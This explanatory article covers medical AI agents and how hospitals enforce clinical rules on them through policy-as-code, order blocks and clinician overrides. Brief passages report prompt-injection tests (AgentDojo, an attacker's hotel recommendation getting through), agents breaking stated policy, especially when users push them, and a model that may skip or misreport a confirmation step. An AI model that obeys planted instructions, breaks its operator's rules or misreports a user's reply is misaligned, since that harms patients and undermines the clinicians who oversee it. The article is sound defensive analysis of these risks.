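# Clinician override of medical AI agents when policy cannot be reduced to formal rules

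## Medical AI agents, the rules that bind them, and what an override is

A medical AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out clinical tasks. It reads a patient's record, looks things up, drafts an order for a drug or a test, and in some settings files that order itself. Hospitals can set rules for the agent and have a program check each action against them before it takes effect, blocking any that fail. The rules come from policy, meaning the guidelines, hospital protocols, drug labels, coverage rules and laws that govern care. Much clinical policy is too loose for a program to apply, because it contains phrases like "unless clinically indicated", allows for exceptions, or conflicts with another policy for the same patient. A clinician then has to decide, and sometimes the right decision goes against the rule. An override is a clinician's recorded decision to set aside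 a rule's block, or an agent's recommendation, in a particular case.

### From request to order

People in the field use the word "agent" loosely, so it helps to define it by how a system works. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, mapped 557 studies published up to July 2026. They included a system only if it worked towards a goal over several steps and had an explicit means of doing so, such as planning, calling outside tools, keeping memory between steps or revising its work after feedback. A system that finds a patient's warfarin dose, reads the latest clotting result and drafts a changed order meets this definition, while a chatbot that answers a question about warfarin does not.

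Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, built a test bed that shows the mechanics well. It is a working electronic health record (EHR), the kind of system that holds patient data and receives orders in a hospital or clinic, and it comes with 100 tasks from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. A run goes like this:

1. The agent receives an instruction in plain language, with its role, the patient's identifier, the date and what it must deliver.
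2. The language model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that a program can carry out. Usually this is a search for diagnoses, lab results, notes or current medications.
3. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the model's working history. The model then picks its next call.
4. Once the model has arrived at a treatment, it makes a call that writes to the record. For a drug, that call creates a medication order.
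5. The run ends when the agent gives a final answer or reaches a step limit.

The tasks took 27 tool calls on average. Unlike searches, write calls change the record, so they are the natural place for a check. The agent also sees only the parts of the record it has searched for. If it skips the medication list, it can order an antibiotic without having seen that the patient takes warfarin.

The best of the twelve models in those May 2026 results completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, and only 28% on every one of three attempts. Newer models may well do better. The failures came from searching, reasoning and acting alike, which makes the work harder for a clinician to check because there is no single stage to focus on.

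In that test the agent acts on the record without human review, but in the products now reaching clinics, a clinician reviews its work first. Oracle Health's agent listens to an appointment and drafts orders for lab tests, imaging and prescriptions, which a physician reviews and approves, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. The EHR vendor Epic gives a similar account of its assistant, Art, in a pilot that began at Ochsner Health in Louisiana in August 2026. A physician assistant there spent the first fifteen minutes of a visit on a heart-surgery patient's incisions and diet while Art drafted orders for the medications they discussed.

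The reach of these systems is growing. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reported in October that Epic's agents can now fetch information from other companies' applications and perform tasks in them. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported the same month that the company was considering agents for routine visits to reduce appointment delays.

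As of late 2025, medical AI agents did very little on their own. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and clinical users in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all of them said that current systems need continuing human oversight, and one researcher put the systems' autonomy at 0%. The interviewees' reasons had as much to do with liability, regulation and safety as with ability. Agents were in use for paperwork (visit notes, billing, scheduling and requests for insurers' prior authorization) and for decision support where a clinician signs off. One interviewee described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes per patient to five, with the clinician still reviewing the settings before they change. Autonomous diagnosis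 and real-time intervention in acute care had not yet been achieved.

The interviewees also had no common definition of "agentic", and one would not apply the word to most systems now in use. The sample was small and grew partly by referral, and insiders' beliefs about deployment are weaker evidence than a count of deployments. A live trial in Utah, where AI renews prescriptions, is already in tension with those beliefs.

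### The blocked antibiotic

Consider a patient who takes warfarin and develops Pneumocystis pneumonia.

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it to prevent strokes and dangerous clots. Its margin of safety is narrow. *Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes* (2014) reports that an average of 1.7% to 3% of patients have major bleeding each year and 0.6% to 0.8% have fatal bleeding. Doctors monitor the drug's effect with a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR), and usually aim for a value between 2 and 3. Bleeding is associated with INR values above 5 and with taking certain other drugs at the same time.

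Pneumocystis pneumonia is a fungal lung infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems and can kill them. The standard treatment is a combination antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. AETC's *Diagnosis and Management of Pneumocystis Pneumonia*, a guide for clinicians, lists it first among the options for mild disease and gives 21 days as the typical length of treatment in people with HIV. However, sulfamethoxazole slows the liver's breakdown of warfarin, which raises the patient's warfarin level and INR and may cause bleeding.

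An agent reads this patient's record and drafts an order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The hospital's software blocks the order because it has a rule against giving that drug with warfarin. The rule is a good one. For an ordinary bladder infection, a doctor would pick another antibiotic. For this pneumonia, the other drugs are second choices, and a clinician can often manage the bleeding risk by lowering the warfarin dose and repeating the INR test every few days. The blocked drug may therefore still be the right one, though a recent stomach bleed, for example, would be a strong reason against it.

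In 2006 two academic medical centers in Philadelphia began a randomized trial of a near-total block on ordering warfarin and this antibiotic together. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) summarizes the background: clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those that look clinically unimportant. The block stopped more orders than ordinary practice did. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months, Penn Medicine reported, because four patients had gone without warfarin or the antibiotic when they needed it, though none came to harm.

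### Well-formed orders and wrong ones

A formal grammar, in the strict sense, is a set of rules that fixes which strings of symbols are valid. A very small one for drug orders could look like this:

```
order     → drug dose route frequency
drug      → "warfarin" | "trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole"
dose      → number "mg"
route     → "by mouth" | "intravenously"
frequency → "once daily" | "every 8 hours"
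```

The first line means that an order consists of a drug, a dose, a route and a frequency, in that sequence. The vertical bar means "or". "Warfarin 5 mg by mouth once daily" fits the grammar, but a program can reject "Warfarin by mouth once daily" without any medical knowledge, because the dose is missing. This check is useful because one of the people Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed singled out a missing milligram amount as immediately dangerous.

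But an order can fit the grammar and still be wrong, such as "warfarin 500 mg by mouth once daily", which is roughly a hundred times a normal dose.

Catching that error takes rules about more than the shape of the order. The sense of "formal grammar" that matters for agents is therefore wider, covering any rule language in which a program can decide whether to allow an action. These rules use predicates, which are conditions that a program evaluates as true or false. The interaction rule uses two predicates, blocking an order if it contains trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and the patient takes warfarin. Constraint enforcement means checking an agent's proposed action against such rules before it takes effect, and blocking it if it fails.

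If the rules include a maximum dose, the program correctly rejects the 500 mg order. The antibiotic order is a harder case. It is well formed and its dose is sensible, but both predicates are true, so the program blocks it as designed. Neither predicate includes the pneumonia, so the program cannot weigh it.

Liu and colleagues could use a program to check whether an agent had ordered the required drug at the required dose and frequency, because physicians had reviewed the correct answer to each task beforehand. They used a language model to score the written notes and much of the clinical reasoning against a rubric. A hospital treating a new patient has no reviewed answer to check the agent's work against.

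### Hard constraints and soft norms

A hard constraint is a rule the system enforces without exception. A soft norm is a rule that holds by default, but an authorised clinician may set it aside with a reason. A hospital might make it a hard constraint that every order names a patient, since nobody can think of a case where an order without one would be right. The warfarin rule is a soft norm because the pneumonia case is an exception to it.

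Ordering screens have their own terms, which do not match these perfectly. A prescriber cannot get past a hard stop at the point of ordering, but can get past a soft stop, usually by giving a reason. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* describes how doctors who met the block in the Philadelphia trial had to call the pharmacy before they could go on. The screen therefore showed something close to a hard stop, although the rule behind it was a soft norm, because the pharmacy could grant an exception by phone. This arrangement assumes that the prescriber can make a call, so an agent that meets the same screen cannot continue unless its designers have given it a way to reach a person.

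### What changes when software makes the proposal

Overriding began with warnings to human prescribers. The rules behind those warnings descend from expert systems of the 1970s such as MYCIN, which advised on antimicrobial therapy. Fan and colleagues call the reasoning of such systems transparent but brittle, because people had to write and maintain all the knowledge by hand. By 2005, order-entry software used rules of this sort. Davis (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, discussed a primary care system that alerted physicians when an order risked one of five kinds of drug harm, including kidney and liver damage. The physician could proceed, revise or cancel the order, or request more lab tests. Overriding the alerts became routine in many places. In the comparison group of the Philadelphia trial, clinicians withheld the drug after only 13.5% of alerts.

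In all of these cases, a person proposed an action and software flagged it. With an agent, software also makes the proposal. The clinician who sees the block did not choose the drug, may not have read the notes the agent retrieved, and now has two conflicting machine outputs. The location of the check also matters more, because a rule in the order-entry screen covers only what passes through that screen, and agents are starting to act in other applications. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that agents increase the need for bounded permissions, auditability, error recovery and escalation to humans.

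### Four acts that people confuse

People often use "human in the loop" for several acts that differ in who performs them and how they affect the rule.

| Act | Who acts | What it does | In the warfarin case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overriding a rule | Clinician | Lets through an action that a rule has blocked | The physician orders the antibiotic despite the block and records why |
| Overriding a recommendation | Clinician | Rejects or changes what the agent proposed | The physician drops the antibiotic and chooses another drug |
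| Escalation | The system | Passes the case to a clinician instead of deciding it | The blocked order goes to the physician on duty |
| Approval | Clinician | Consents to an action that the rules allow but do not let the agent take alone | The physician signs the agent's order for an INR test |

In this case, the agent's recommendation conflicts with the interaction rule, so a physician who overrides one follows the other. A hospital that logged both as "overrides" would learn very little from the total, because frequent overrides of a rule suggest that the rule is too broad, while frequent overrides of recommendations suggest that the agent prescribes badly.

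The psychology also differs. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after seeing too many irrelevant ones. When an agent's order is blocked, both make the physician more likely to approve it without careful review. When there is no block and the agent is wrong, automation bias makes the physician less likely to perform the override the patient needs.

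The accounts of Oracle's and Epic's products describe approval, which does not set aside any rule. A product can have a good approval step but no override path. The physician can then sign or delete whatever the agent drafted, but cannot release an order that a rule has stopped. Escalation only passes the case to someone who can decide it.

Most research prototypes don't let a user intervene while the agent is running. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) reviewed 49 papers on medical agents from October 2023 to June 2025 and scored each system on 29 features as fully, partially or not implemented. For a full score on "human-in-the-loop", a system had to let a user confirm, approve or redirect the agent during a run. Six of the 49 systems (about 12%) did so fully, one did so partially, and 42 did not.

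Most of the gap between this figure and the near-total human oversight that interviewees reported probably comes from what each study counted. Vatsal and colleagues left out human control that comes only before the run or after the output, so a prototype whose every answer goes to a doctor at the end is still counted among the 42. They also treated a mechanism as absent if a paper merely asserted it. And the papers describe research systems, many of which have never been used with patients. The 12% is therefore a poor guide to how many hospital agents have a clinician watching them. It is better evidence that researchers have seldom built a way for a clinician to step in during a run, which is when a blocked order would require it.

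About 53% of the systems had no self-monitoring that lets an agent detect its own uncertainty and defer to a clinician, and about 61% had no method for reconciling contradictory information. If an agent without either were given both the warfarin rule and the pneumonia guideline, nothing in its design would flag the conflict or hand the case to a person.

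## How a clinical policy is turned into enforced rules, and how much of it can be

The simplest way to give an agent a policy is to write it into the agent's instructions, but that doesn't enforce the policy. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) gave a medical records agent a safety policy this way, and it still broke the policy in 23% to 39% of ordinary tasks, depending on which tools it had. To enforce a policy, a hospital has to have a separate program check each action instead of leaving the decision to the model.

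### From valid text to the history of a run

Enforcement methods differ in how much information they can use. The weakest checks only the form of the model's output, while stronger ones compare an order with the patient's record or with everything the agent has done so far.

Grammar-constrained decoding is at the weak end. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The decoding software works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits the grammar. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and then renormalises, which means scaling up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, give the formula, here in slightly simpler notation:

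$$P_G(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbb{1}[y_t \in M_G(y_{<t})]}{\sum_{v \in M_G(y_{<t})} P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $y_t$ is a candidate for the next token. $M_G(y_{<t})$ is the set of tokens that the grammar $G$ still permits, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for tokens in that set and 0 for the rest.

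The output always fits the grammar, but it may differ from what the model would have written without it. The small grammar for drug orders in the previous section allowed only two frequencies, "once daily" and "every 8 hours". Suppose the model is about to write "twice daily", and gives "twice" a probability of 0.90, "once" 0.07 and "every" 0.03. The grammar rules out "twice", and the software divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.10, which gives 0.70 for "once" and 0.30 for "every". The software will then usually pick "once", which produces a valid order for half the intended doses.

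Tuccio and colleagues attribute this kind of error to the software deciding one token at a time, without accounting for how good the valid continuations are. Extra training reduced the problem on three language tasks, none of them medical. For clinical content, it seems safer to let the model finish the order and then reject it than to mask tokens as it writes, because only the rejection is visible.

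Building the mask is also harder than writing its formula. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) explains that a model's tokens do not line up with the symbols of a grammar, so one token may contain the end of a dose and the start of a route. The paper's tool works out in advance which symbols each token could produce from each point in the text, and then needs 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. The paper also reports that some existing tools masked tokens the grammar allows. In a hospital, such a bug could make a legitimate drug impossible to order, with no message to explain why.

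A schema check tests a finished tool call against a schema, which lists the required fields and their types. It rejects an order that has no dose or has a word where the dose should be a number, but it can't detect a number that isn't a sensible dose.

A program can check the arguments of a tool call by comparing them with fixed limits, with each other or with the patient's record. For example, it can confirm that a dose is below the maximum, or that the patient named in the order is the one whose record the agent opened. The warfarin rule is of this type.

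Temporal rules concern the order of events. Hong and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that can't use any other tool until it has authenticated the customer. A hospital could similarly refuse every drug order until the agent has retrieved the patient's medication list, which would stop an agent that hadn't checked for warfarin.

Information-flow rules allow or block an action based on where the data behind it came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a tool that records every message, tool call and result, and the earlier events each may depend on. Before an action takes effect, FORGE traces it back through these events, so it can block an email to an outsider if the text depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, and allow the same email if it depends on neither. In one test on a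 multi-agent system that monitors drug side effects, agents with only written instructions made 40 unauthorised queries to a US Food and Drug Administration database over 15 trials, while agents with FORGE made none.

Rules of this kind can make agents less able to complete ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against hidden instructions meant to hijack them, FORGE cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a coarser information-flow policy, ordinary task success fell to 33.2%.

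In forced confirmation, the program asks the user a question and waits for the answer instead of judging the order. The program has to ask the question itself, because a model given that task may skip it or misreport the reply. Forced confirmation can stop any action, however complicated the reasons for concern, but how well it works depends on how much attention the user pays.

### The warfarin rule in code

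Policy-as-code means writing a policy as code that a separate engine evaluates. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, is one of the languages for this. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, chose it for a medical agent because it is easy to read and because its tools can check a set of rules for errors and contradictions. In Cedar, the interaction rule from the running example could look like this:

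```
permit (principal, action, resource);

@id("no_tmp_smx_with_warfarin")
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
  action == Action::"order_medication" &&
  context.drug == "trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole" &&
  context has takes_warfarin &&
  context.takes_warfarin == true
};
```

The three words in brackets stand for who is acting, what they are doing and what they are doing it to. Since the rule leaves them open, it applies to every agent. The "permit" line allows everything by default, and a "forbid" rule that matches outranks it. The symbol "&&" means "and". For the patient with pneumonia, the engine gets these values:

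| Condition | Value |
| --- | --- |
| The action is a medication order | True |
| The drug is trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | True |
| The software has a value for whether the patient takes warfarin | True |
| That value is "true" | True |
| Result | The "forbid" rule matches, so the engine blocks the order |

To make the rule take account of the pneumonia, its author could add an exception before the final semicolon:

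```
unless {
  context has pneumocystis_confirmed &&
  context.pneumocystis_confirmed == true
}
```

The order now goes through. But it would also go through for a patient who had a stomach bleed last week, or when nobody has lowered the warfarin dose or arranged another INR test. The rule's author can add conditions for these cases if the record holds each fact in a form a program can read, but some terms in clinical policy cannot be reduced to a list of conditions. The author has also written a soft norm as a hard constraint, because the code gives physicians no way to override the rule.

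What should happen when the software doesn't know whether the patient takes warfarin? The rule above lets the order through, since it blocks only when the value is present and true. A cautious author would replace the last two conditions with this one:

```
!(context has takes_warfarin && context.takes_warfarin == false)
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule now blocks the antibiotic unless the software has established that the patient does not take warfarin. This version is safer when records are incomplete, but it will delay treatment for many patients who have never taken warfarin. Mondl and colleagues' published code contains both kinds of rule. Choosing between them is a clinical decision that a programmer could easily make without noticing.

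The engine also depends on other software for its facts. Cedar keeps no memory between checks, so Mondl and colleagues wrote a program that goes through the agent's run and computes values such as "this call concerns a different patient from the earlier ones". The program has to simplify, and when a drug order carries several codes for the same drug, it passes only the first to Cedar. A warfarin rule that relied on these codes would miss an order that listed the relevant code second.

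*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) sketches a specification that a clinician could read more easily. Before the agent recommends any dose, the system checks the patient's allergies and current medicines for contraindications. If it finds one, it blocks the recommendation and puts the case in a high-priority queue. The specification also names the committee that owns it and the two officers who must approve changes, which Cedar code does not do by itself. But it is an illustration that no one has run, and a hospital would have to write thousands of rules to replace the single line "check known contraindications".

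### Earlier languages for clinical guidelines

Researchers were writing clinical policy for computers long before language models existed. *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* dates the first attempts to the early 1980s and describes a wave of new languages for this purpose from the late 1990s. Four of the best-known languages could each express a different part of the warfarin case.

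| Language | What one unit of it holds | What it could express in the warfarin case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arden Syntax | One decision: when it becomes relevant, its conditions and the resulting action | Warn when someone orders the antibiotic for a patient on warfarin |
| GLIF (Guideline Interchange Format) | A flowchart of decisions and actions | If the infection is in the bladder, choose another drug; if it is Pneumocystis pneumonia, continue to the treatment steps |
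| PROforma | A network of tasks that run in sequence or in parallel | Start the antibiotic, lower the warfarin dose and repeat the INR test every few days |
| Clinical Quality Language (CQL) | A query over coded patient data | Find patients with an active warfarin order whose latest INR is above 3 |

The main distinction in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* is between Arden Syntax, in which each module encodes an individual decision, and languages like GLIF and PROforma, which describe many connected decisions over time. A physician who gives both drugs safely is following a plan with several steps, which GLIF or PROforma can represent. A rule that blocks single orders cannot represent the plan, so it treats the first step of a sound plan as a mistake.

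According to *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies*, these languages had little practical use, largely because hospitals' record systems stored data differently and guidelines had no standard way to query them. The number of guidelines was also a problem. In November 2015, a US clearing house listed 486 for hypertension alone.

CQL avoids part of this problem because it works with FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. However, *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* notes that CQL can read only structured data, such as diagnosis codes and lab values. If the only evidence of this patient's pneumonia is a sentence in a radiology report, a CQL query will not find it. *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language*, an October 2026 study, still describes the evidence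 of validated use in production as limited.

All four languages can check that a rule is well formed and, to varying degrees, that it uses the right types of data. Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* that none of the four can check whether a rule rests on an appropriate kind of evidence. Their own language can, but they have demonstrated it only for classifying genetic variants. None of these languages will report an error if a hospital writes "takes aspirin" where it meant "takes warfarin".

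### How much of a policy a program can enforce

Nobody has measured what share of real hospital policy a program could enforce. The closest estimate comes from Hong and colleagues, who used MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with 300 tasks such as checking results and ordering medication. It had no safety policy, so they made one, and left most of the work to language models to keep their own preferences out of it:

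1. They described the agent's purpose and tools to GPT-5.2 and asked for verifiable safety rules, without mentioning enforcement. This gave 50 rules.
2. They ran an automated hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and derives requirements to prevent them. This gave 5,138 candidates.
3. They drew 205 of the candidates at random, had a language model consolidate them into 77, and drew 20 of those at random.
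4. They split the 20 into 43 single requirements and removed 5 duplicates, which left 38.

The policy had 88 rules. Hong and colleagues excluded 31 because they only gave information, concerned the wider system rather than the agent, or were impossible with the available tools. They judged that code could enforce 34 of the remaining 57 (60%). They counted a rule as enforceable if at least one of six methods would work: schema checks, argument checks, temporal rules, information-flow rules, forced confirmation, or response templates, which replace the model's own words with fixed text.

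They found higher shares of enforceable rules outside medicine. In τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, 42 of 51 rules (82%) were enforceable, and in CAR-bench, a test of in-car voice assistants, 17 of 18 (94%) were. The medical rules also needed more elaborate methods. Argument checks alone covered 81% of the enforceable customer-service rules but only 47% of the enforceable medical ones, and all five rules that required temporal or information-flow methods were medical.

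The rules that code could not enforce fell into four kinds:

- **Manner.** A medical assistant must stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgment.
- **Invention.** An agent must not state anything that did not come from the user or its tools.
- **Procedure.** An agent must collect information in a set sequence over the course of a conversation.
- **Common sense.** An agent must not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks, which leaves open what counts as asking.

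An engineer can sometimes rewrite such a rule so that code can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". The new rule is precise, but it changes the original, because a customer who writes "I want my money back" gets no compensation. A hospital that replaces "unless clinically indicated" with a list of diagnosis codes also gains precision by changing the rule.

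The 60% figure may understate or overstate how much of clinical policy can be enforced. Hong and colleagues call their figures a conservative lower bound, since there may be methods they did not consider. But they asked GPT-5.2 for verifiable rules, and real guidelines are often not verifiable. The figure is also higher because most of the enforceable rules are about record keeping, such as confirming the patient's identity, using the right date and not entering the same order twice. When Mondl and colleagues later worked through the policy, they found nothing they could code in its section on clinical reasoning. For decisions about treatment, the share is probably well below 60%. The comparison with airlines and cars is also loose, because people wrote those policies and a language model wrote this one.

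Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the coded rules. Agents without the rules had the same policy in their instructions. The team gave the medical agent either two generic tools for reading and writing or eight more specific ones, and added the rules to the specific set.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, without coded rules | With coded rules | Tasks completed, without and with |
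| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical records, generic tools | GPT-5 | 39% | 0% | 64%, 67% |
| Medical records, specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 0% | 59%, 67% |
| Medical records, user tries to break the policy, generic tools | GPT-5 | 78% | 0% | Not measured |
| Medical records, user tries to break the policy, specific tools | GPT-5 | 62% | 0% | Not measured |
| Airline service | GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36%, 48% |
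| Airline service | GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68%, 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59%, 72% |

The violation counts had to be zero, because the software rejected every call that broke a coded rule and the team counted only violations of coded rules. The more informative result is that the agents did not get worse at their tasks. Hong and colleagues think this is because a blocked agent receives an error message that explains the problem and can then try again. Some of the gains are too small to distinguish from chance, including both airline results and the medical comparison with generic tools. The models are also old. Newer ones may break fewer rules unaided, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o, but a lower rate does not guarantee that they will follow every rule.

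### Rules that a language model writes

Coding a policy by hand is slow, and several teams now have language models do it. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) convert guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in steps, each producing an intermediate result that a person can inspect. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) extract rules from policy documents on AI into a format with separate fields for conditions and exceptions, which is useful because exceptions are easy to lose when text is converted into rules.

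Mondl and colleagues applied the idea to Hong and colleagues' medical policy. One language model wrote Cedar rules from the policy, the agent's instructions and its tools. Cedar's software checked these for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect. A second model judged whether the rules matched the meaning of the text, and the first model revised them in response. To make the comparison fair, Mondl and colleagues also had a model copy restrictions from the code of Hong and colleagues' server. They then replayed recordings of agents' runs through Cedar and counted how many it blocked.

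Cedar blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to the record, depending on the set of recordings. Most of those runs came from ordinary tasks in which nobody was trying to break the policy. Their figures add up to 253 of 259 such runs blocked (98%), and 99 of 99 in which the user was trying to break it. Mondl and colleagues present this as a strong result, but because Cedar blocked nearly everything in both groups, a block is very weak evidence that a write is dangerous. Some of the blocked writes were presumably correct, since agents had completed about two thirds of the ordinary tasks.

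Two rules produced the most blocks, firing 416 times each. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before a write and get the user's confirmation, and the other requires confirmation of the write itself. Both read the same value in the code, so they are effectively one test. A rule that stops the agent after a tool error fired 346 times. As coded, it blocks the next call even if that call is a corrected attempt, and Hong and colleagues believe their agents recovered from blocks by making corrected attempts.

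Another rule fired 280 times because it rejects any request for a test or service with a priority other than "stat", the hospital term for "immediately". But under the written policy, agents should mark nothing as urgent unless the user says so. The rule came from the server code, where it suited the tasks in the test. In a hospital, it would force an agent to order routine blood tests as emergencies. The rule requiring an allergy check before a drug order fired only three times.

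So the block rate mostly measures how rarely the recorded agents went through a particular confirmation step, and partly how often the rules were too strict. Because these were recordings, a blocked agent could not ask the user and try again, as it would in a clinic. To measure safety, clinicians would have to label each write as right or wrong, and researchers would have to report how many of each the rules blocked. Mondl and colleagues say they evaluated coverage of the policy, not usefulness, and warn that developers switch off protections that are too strict.

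Their claim about coverage also needs care. They write that Hong and colleagues hand-coded 23 of the 88 rules, which seems to conflict with the 34 of 57 reported above. Both numbers are correct:

| What happened to the rule | Number of rules |
| --- | --- |
| Out of scope | 31 |
| In scope, but not enforceable by code | 23 |
| Enforceable, and coded by Hong and colleagues | 23 |
| Enforceable, and already part of the test | 1 |
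| Enforceable, but in need of medical expertise the team lacked | 10 |
| Total | 88 |

The figure of 23 out of 88 understates the coverage of the manual work, because Hong and colleagues judged that only 34 rules could be coded, and they covered 24 of those. The ten they left out matter most for prescribing. One example is the appropriate dosage unit for each drug, which a software team would need a pharmacist to list.

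Mondl and colleagues say that their rules cover more of the policy, but they do not say how many of the 88. They label 19 of the 39 blocking rules in their published code as coming from the policy text and 20 as coming from the server code. They also describe Cedar's block rate as consistently higher than the violation rate that Hong and colleagues found, but with the generic tools Cedar's rate was lower, at 30% against 39% on ordinary tasks and 72% against 78% on adversarial ones. Cedar's rate could not have been lower if it enforced everything that Hong and colleagues did and more, and both teams counted the same way.

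### What enforcement guarantees and what it assumes

According to Palumbo and colleagues, a rule engine guarantees that an action never takes effect if the policy denies it. This guarantee is stronger than any that a model's training or instructions can provide, because it holds even if the model misreads the task or follows an attacker's instructions. But it applies only to the rule as written, and it requires that every relevant action pass through the checker and that the facts given to the checker be true.

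Cedar and FORGE check an agent's tool calls but not what it tells people, so neither would stop it from telling a physician that the antibiotic is safe with warfarin. In the AgentDojo test, some of the attacks that still worked against FORGE were ones where the agent just recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply.

Errors in translating a policy into rules can survive careful checking. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's policy into rules ten times, and revised each translation until it agreed with a language-model judge on every decision in a set of recorded runs. On new tasks, the success rate ranged from 53% to 100%, and only three translations matched the researchers' handwritten rules.

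In the final set of five, seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main error was that the translation required a covered reason for every cancellation, while the original policy required one only if the customer was relying on travel insurance. The recorded runs contained no valid cancellation, so nothing exposed the mistake. The judge was also the same model as the translator, so it would tend to misread the policy in the same way. A drug policy that allows a combination on any of several grounds could be mistranslated in the same way, and a hospital might not find out until the rule blocked a patient's treatment.

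The facts can be wrong too. In FORGE, as in most rule engines of this type, anything the software cannot derive counts as false, so a missing medication list has the same effect as a list without warfarin. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with bad data by introducing faults into tasks based on MedAgentBench. Some searches returned out-of-date results, only part of a patient's history, or another patient's data. Depending on the model, agents failed 32% to 68% of the faulty versions of tasks they could do without faults. The results show that an agent often doesn't recover from such faults, but they don't measure how often hospital systems fail, because the models were small and the researchers chose how often the faults occurred.

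Zhan and colleagues' remedy is software that checks where each result came from and retrieves missing pages. It raised success with all nine model set-ups, by 14 to 47 percentage points on the tasks they could otherwise do. But it also increased the number of runs that left the record in a forbidden state for several models, in one case from 22 to 71 out of 202. Agents that got further with their tasks may have had more chances to write something wrong.

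Sometimes the fact that a rule checks only approximates what the policy means. Mondl and colleagues' allergy rule requires the user to confirm that someone has reviewed the patient's allergies. Their software counts this as done if an earlier message from the user matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none". A physician who types "none" in answer to a different question could satisfy the check, and Cedar would then enforce the rule exactly as written although nobody had reviewed the allergies.

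None of these failures caused the antibiotic to be blocked. The patient does take warfarin, the code matches the hospital's rule, and the order was run through the checker. The order would still be blocked with more reliable data or a better translation of the rule into code.

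## Which clinical decisions resist fixed rules, and why

A fix for the blocked antibiotic has to change the warfarin rule itself, and how much that can help depends on what the rule is missing. Sometimes the rule language can't express the relevant condition. For example, a language that evaluates each order separately can't express "repeat the INR within five days of the first dose", but a language with temporal rules can, so a hospital can solve the problem by switching languages. Other conditions require judgement in any language. A programmer can easily define a predicate named `benefit_outweighs_risk`, but someone still has to decide whether it is true of this patient.

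### What doctors understand and programs cannot read

Drug labels show that whether prescribers can agree on a rule and whether a program can apply it are separate questions. In *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics*, Andrikyan and colleagues (2022) collected every absolute contraindication, meaning a circumstance in which nobody should give the drug, for 158 drugs sold in Germany, the UK and the US. For each of the 3,999 statements, they asked whether nearly all prescribers would agree that it did or didn't apply to a given patient, and whether a program could recognise it from standard medical codes or from an algorithm that an expert could write. They rated 26.8% of the statements as unclear and 62.5% as not codable.

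The ratings for clarity and codability often differ. Only 4.9% of the statements about the immune system were unclear, but 92.7% were not codable. Most of these presumably concern allergy to the drug or one of its ingredients, which any doctor understands but which may have no matching code. Adding codes could help with these, but it would not help much with the statements about the liver, 75.7% of which were unclear. In earlier work cited by Then and colleagues, the same patient with cirrhosis did or did not have "hepatic impairment", depending on the prescriber.

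The 26.8% includes unclear statements that only lack a cut-off, which a committee could supply, so it is not the share of contraindications that need judgement. Also, Then and colleagues did not ask any prescribers whether they would agree, but estimated it. On the other hand, absolute contraindications are among the most rule-like sentences in medicine, and advice on whom to treat is probably vaguer.

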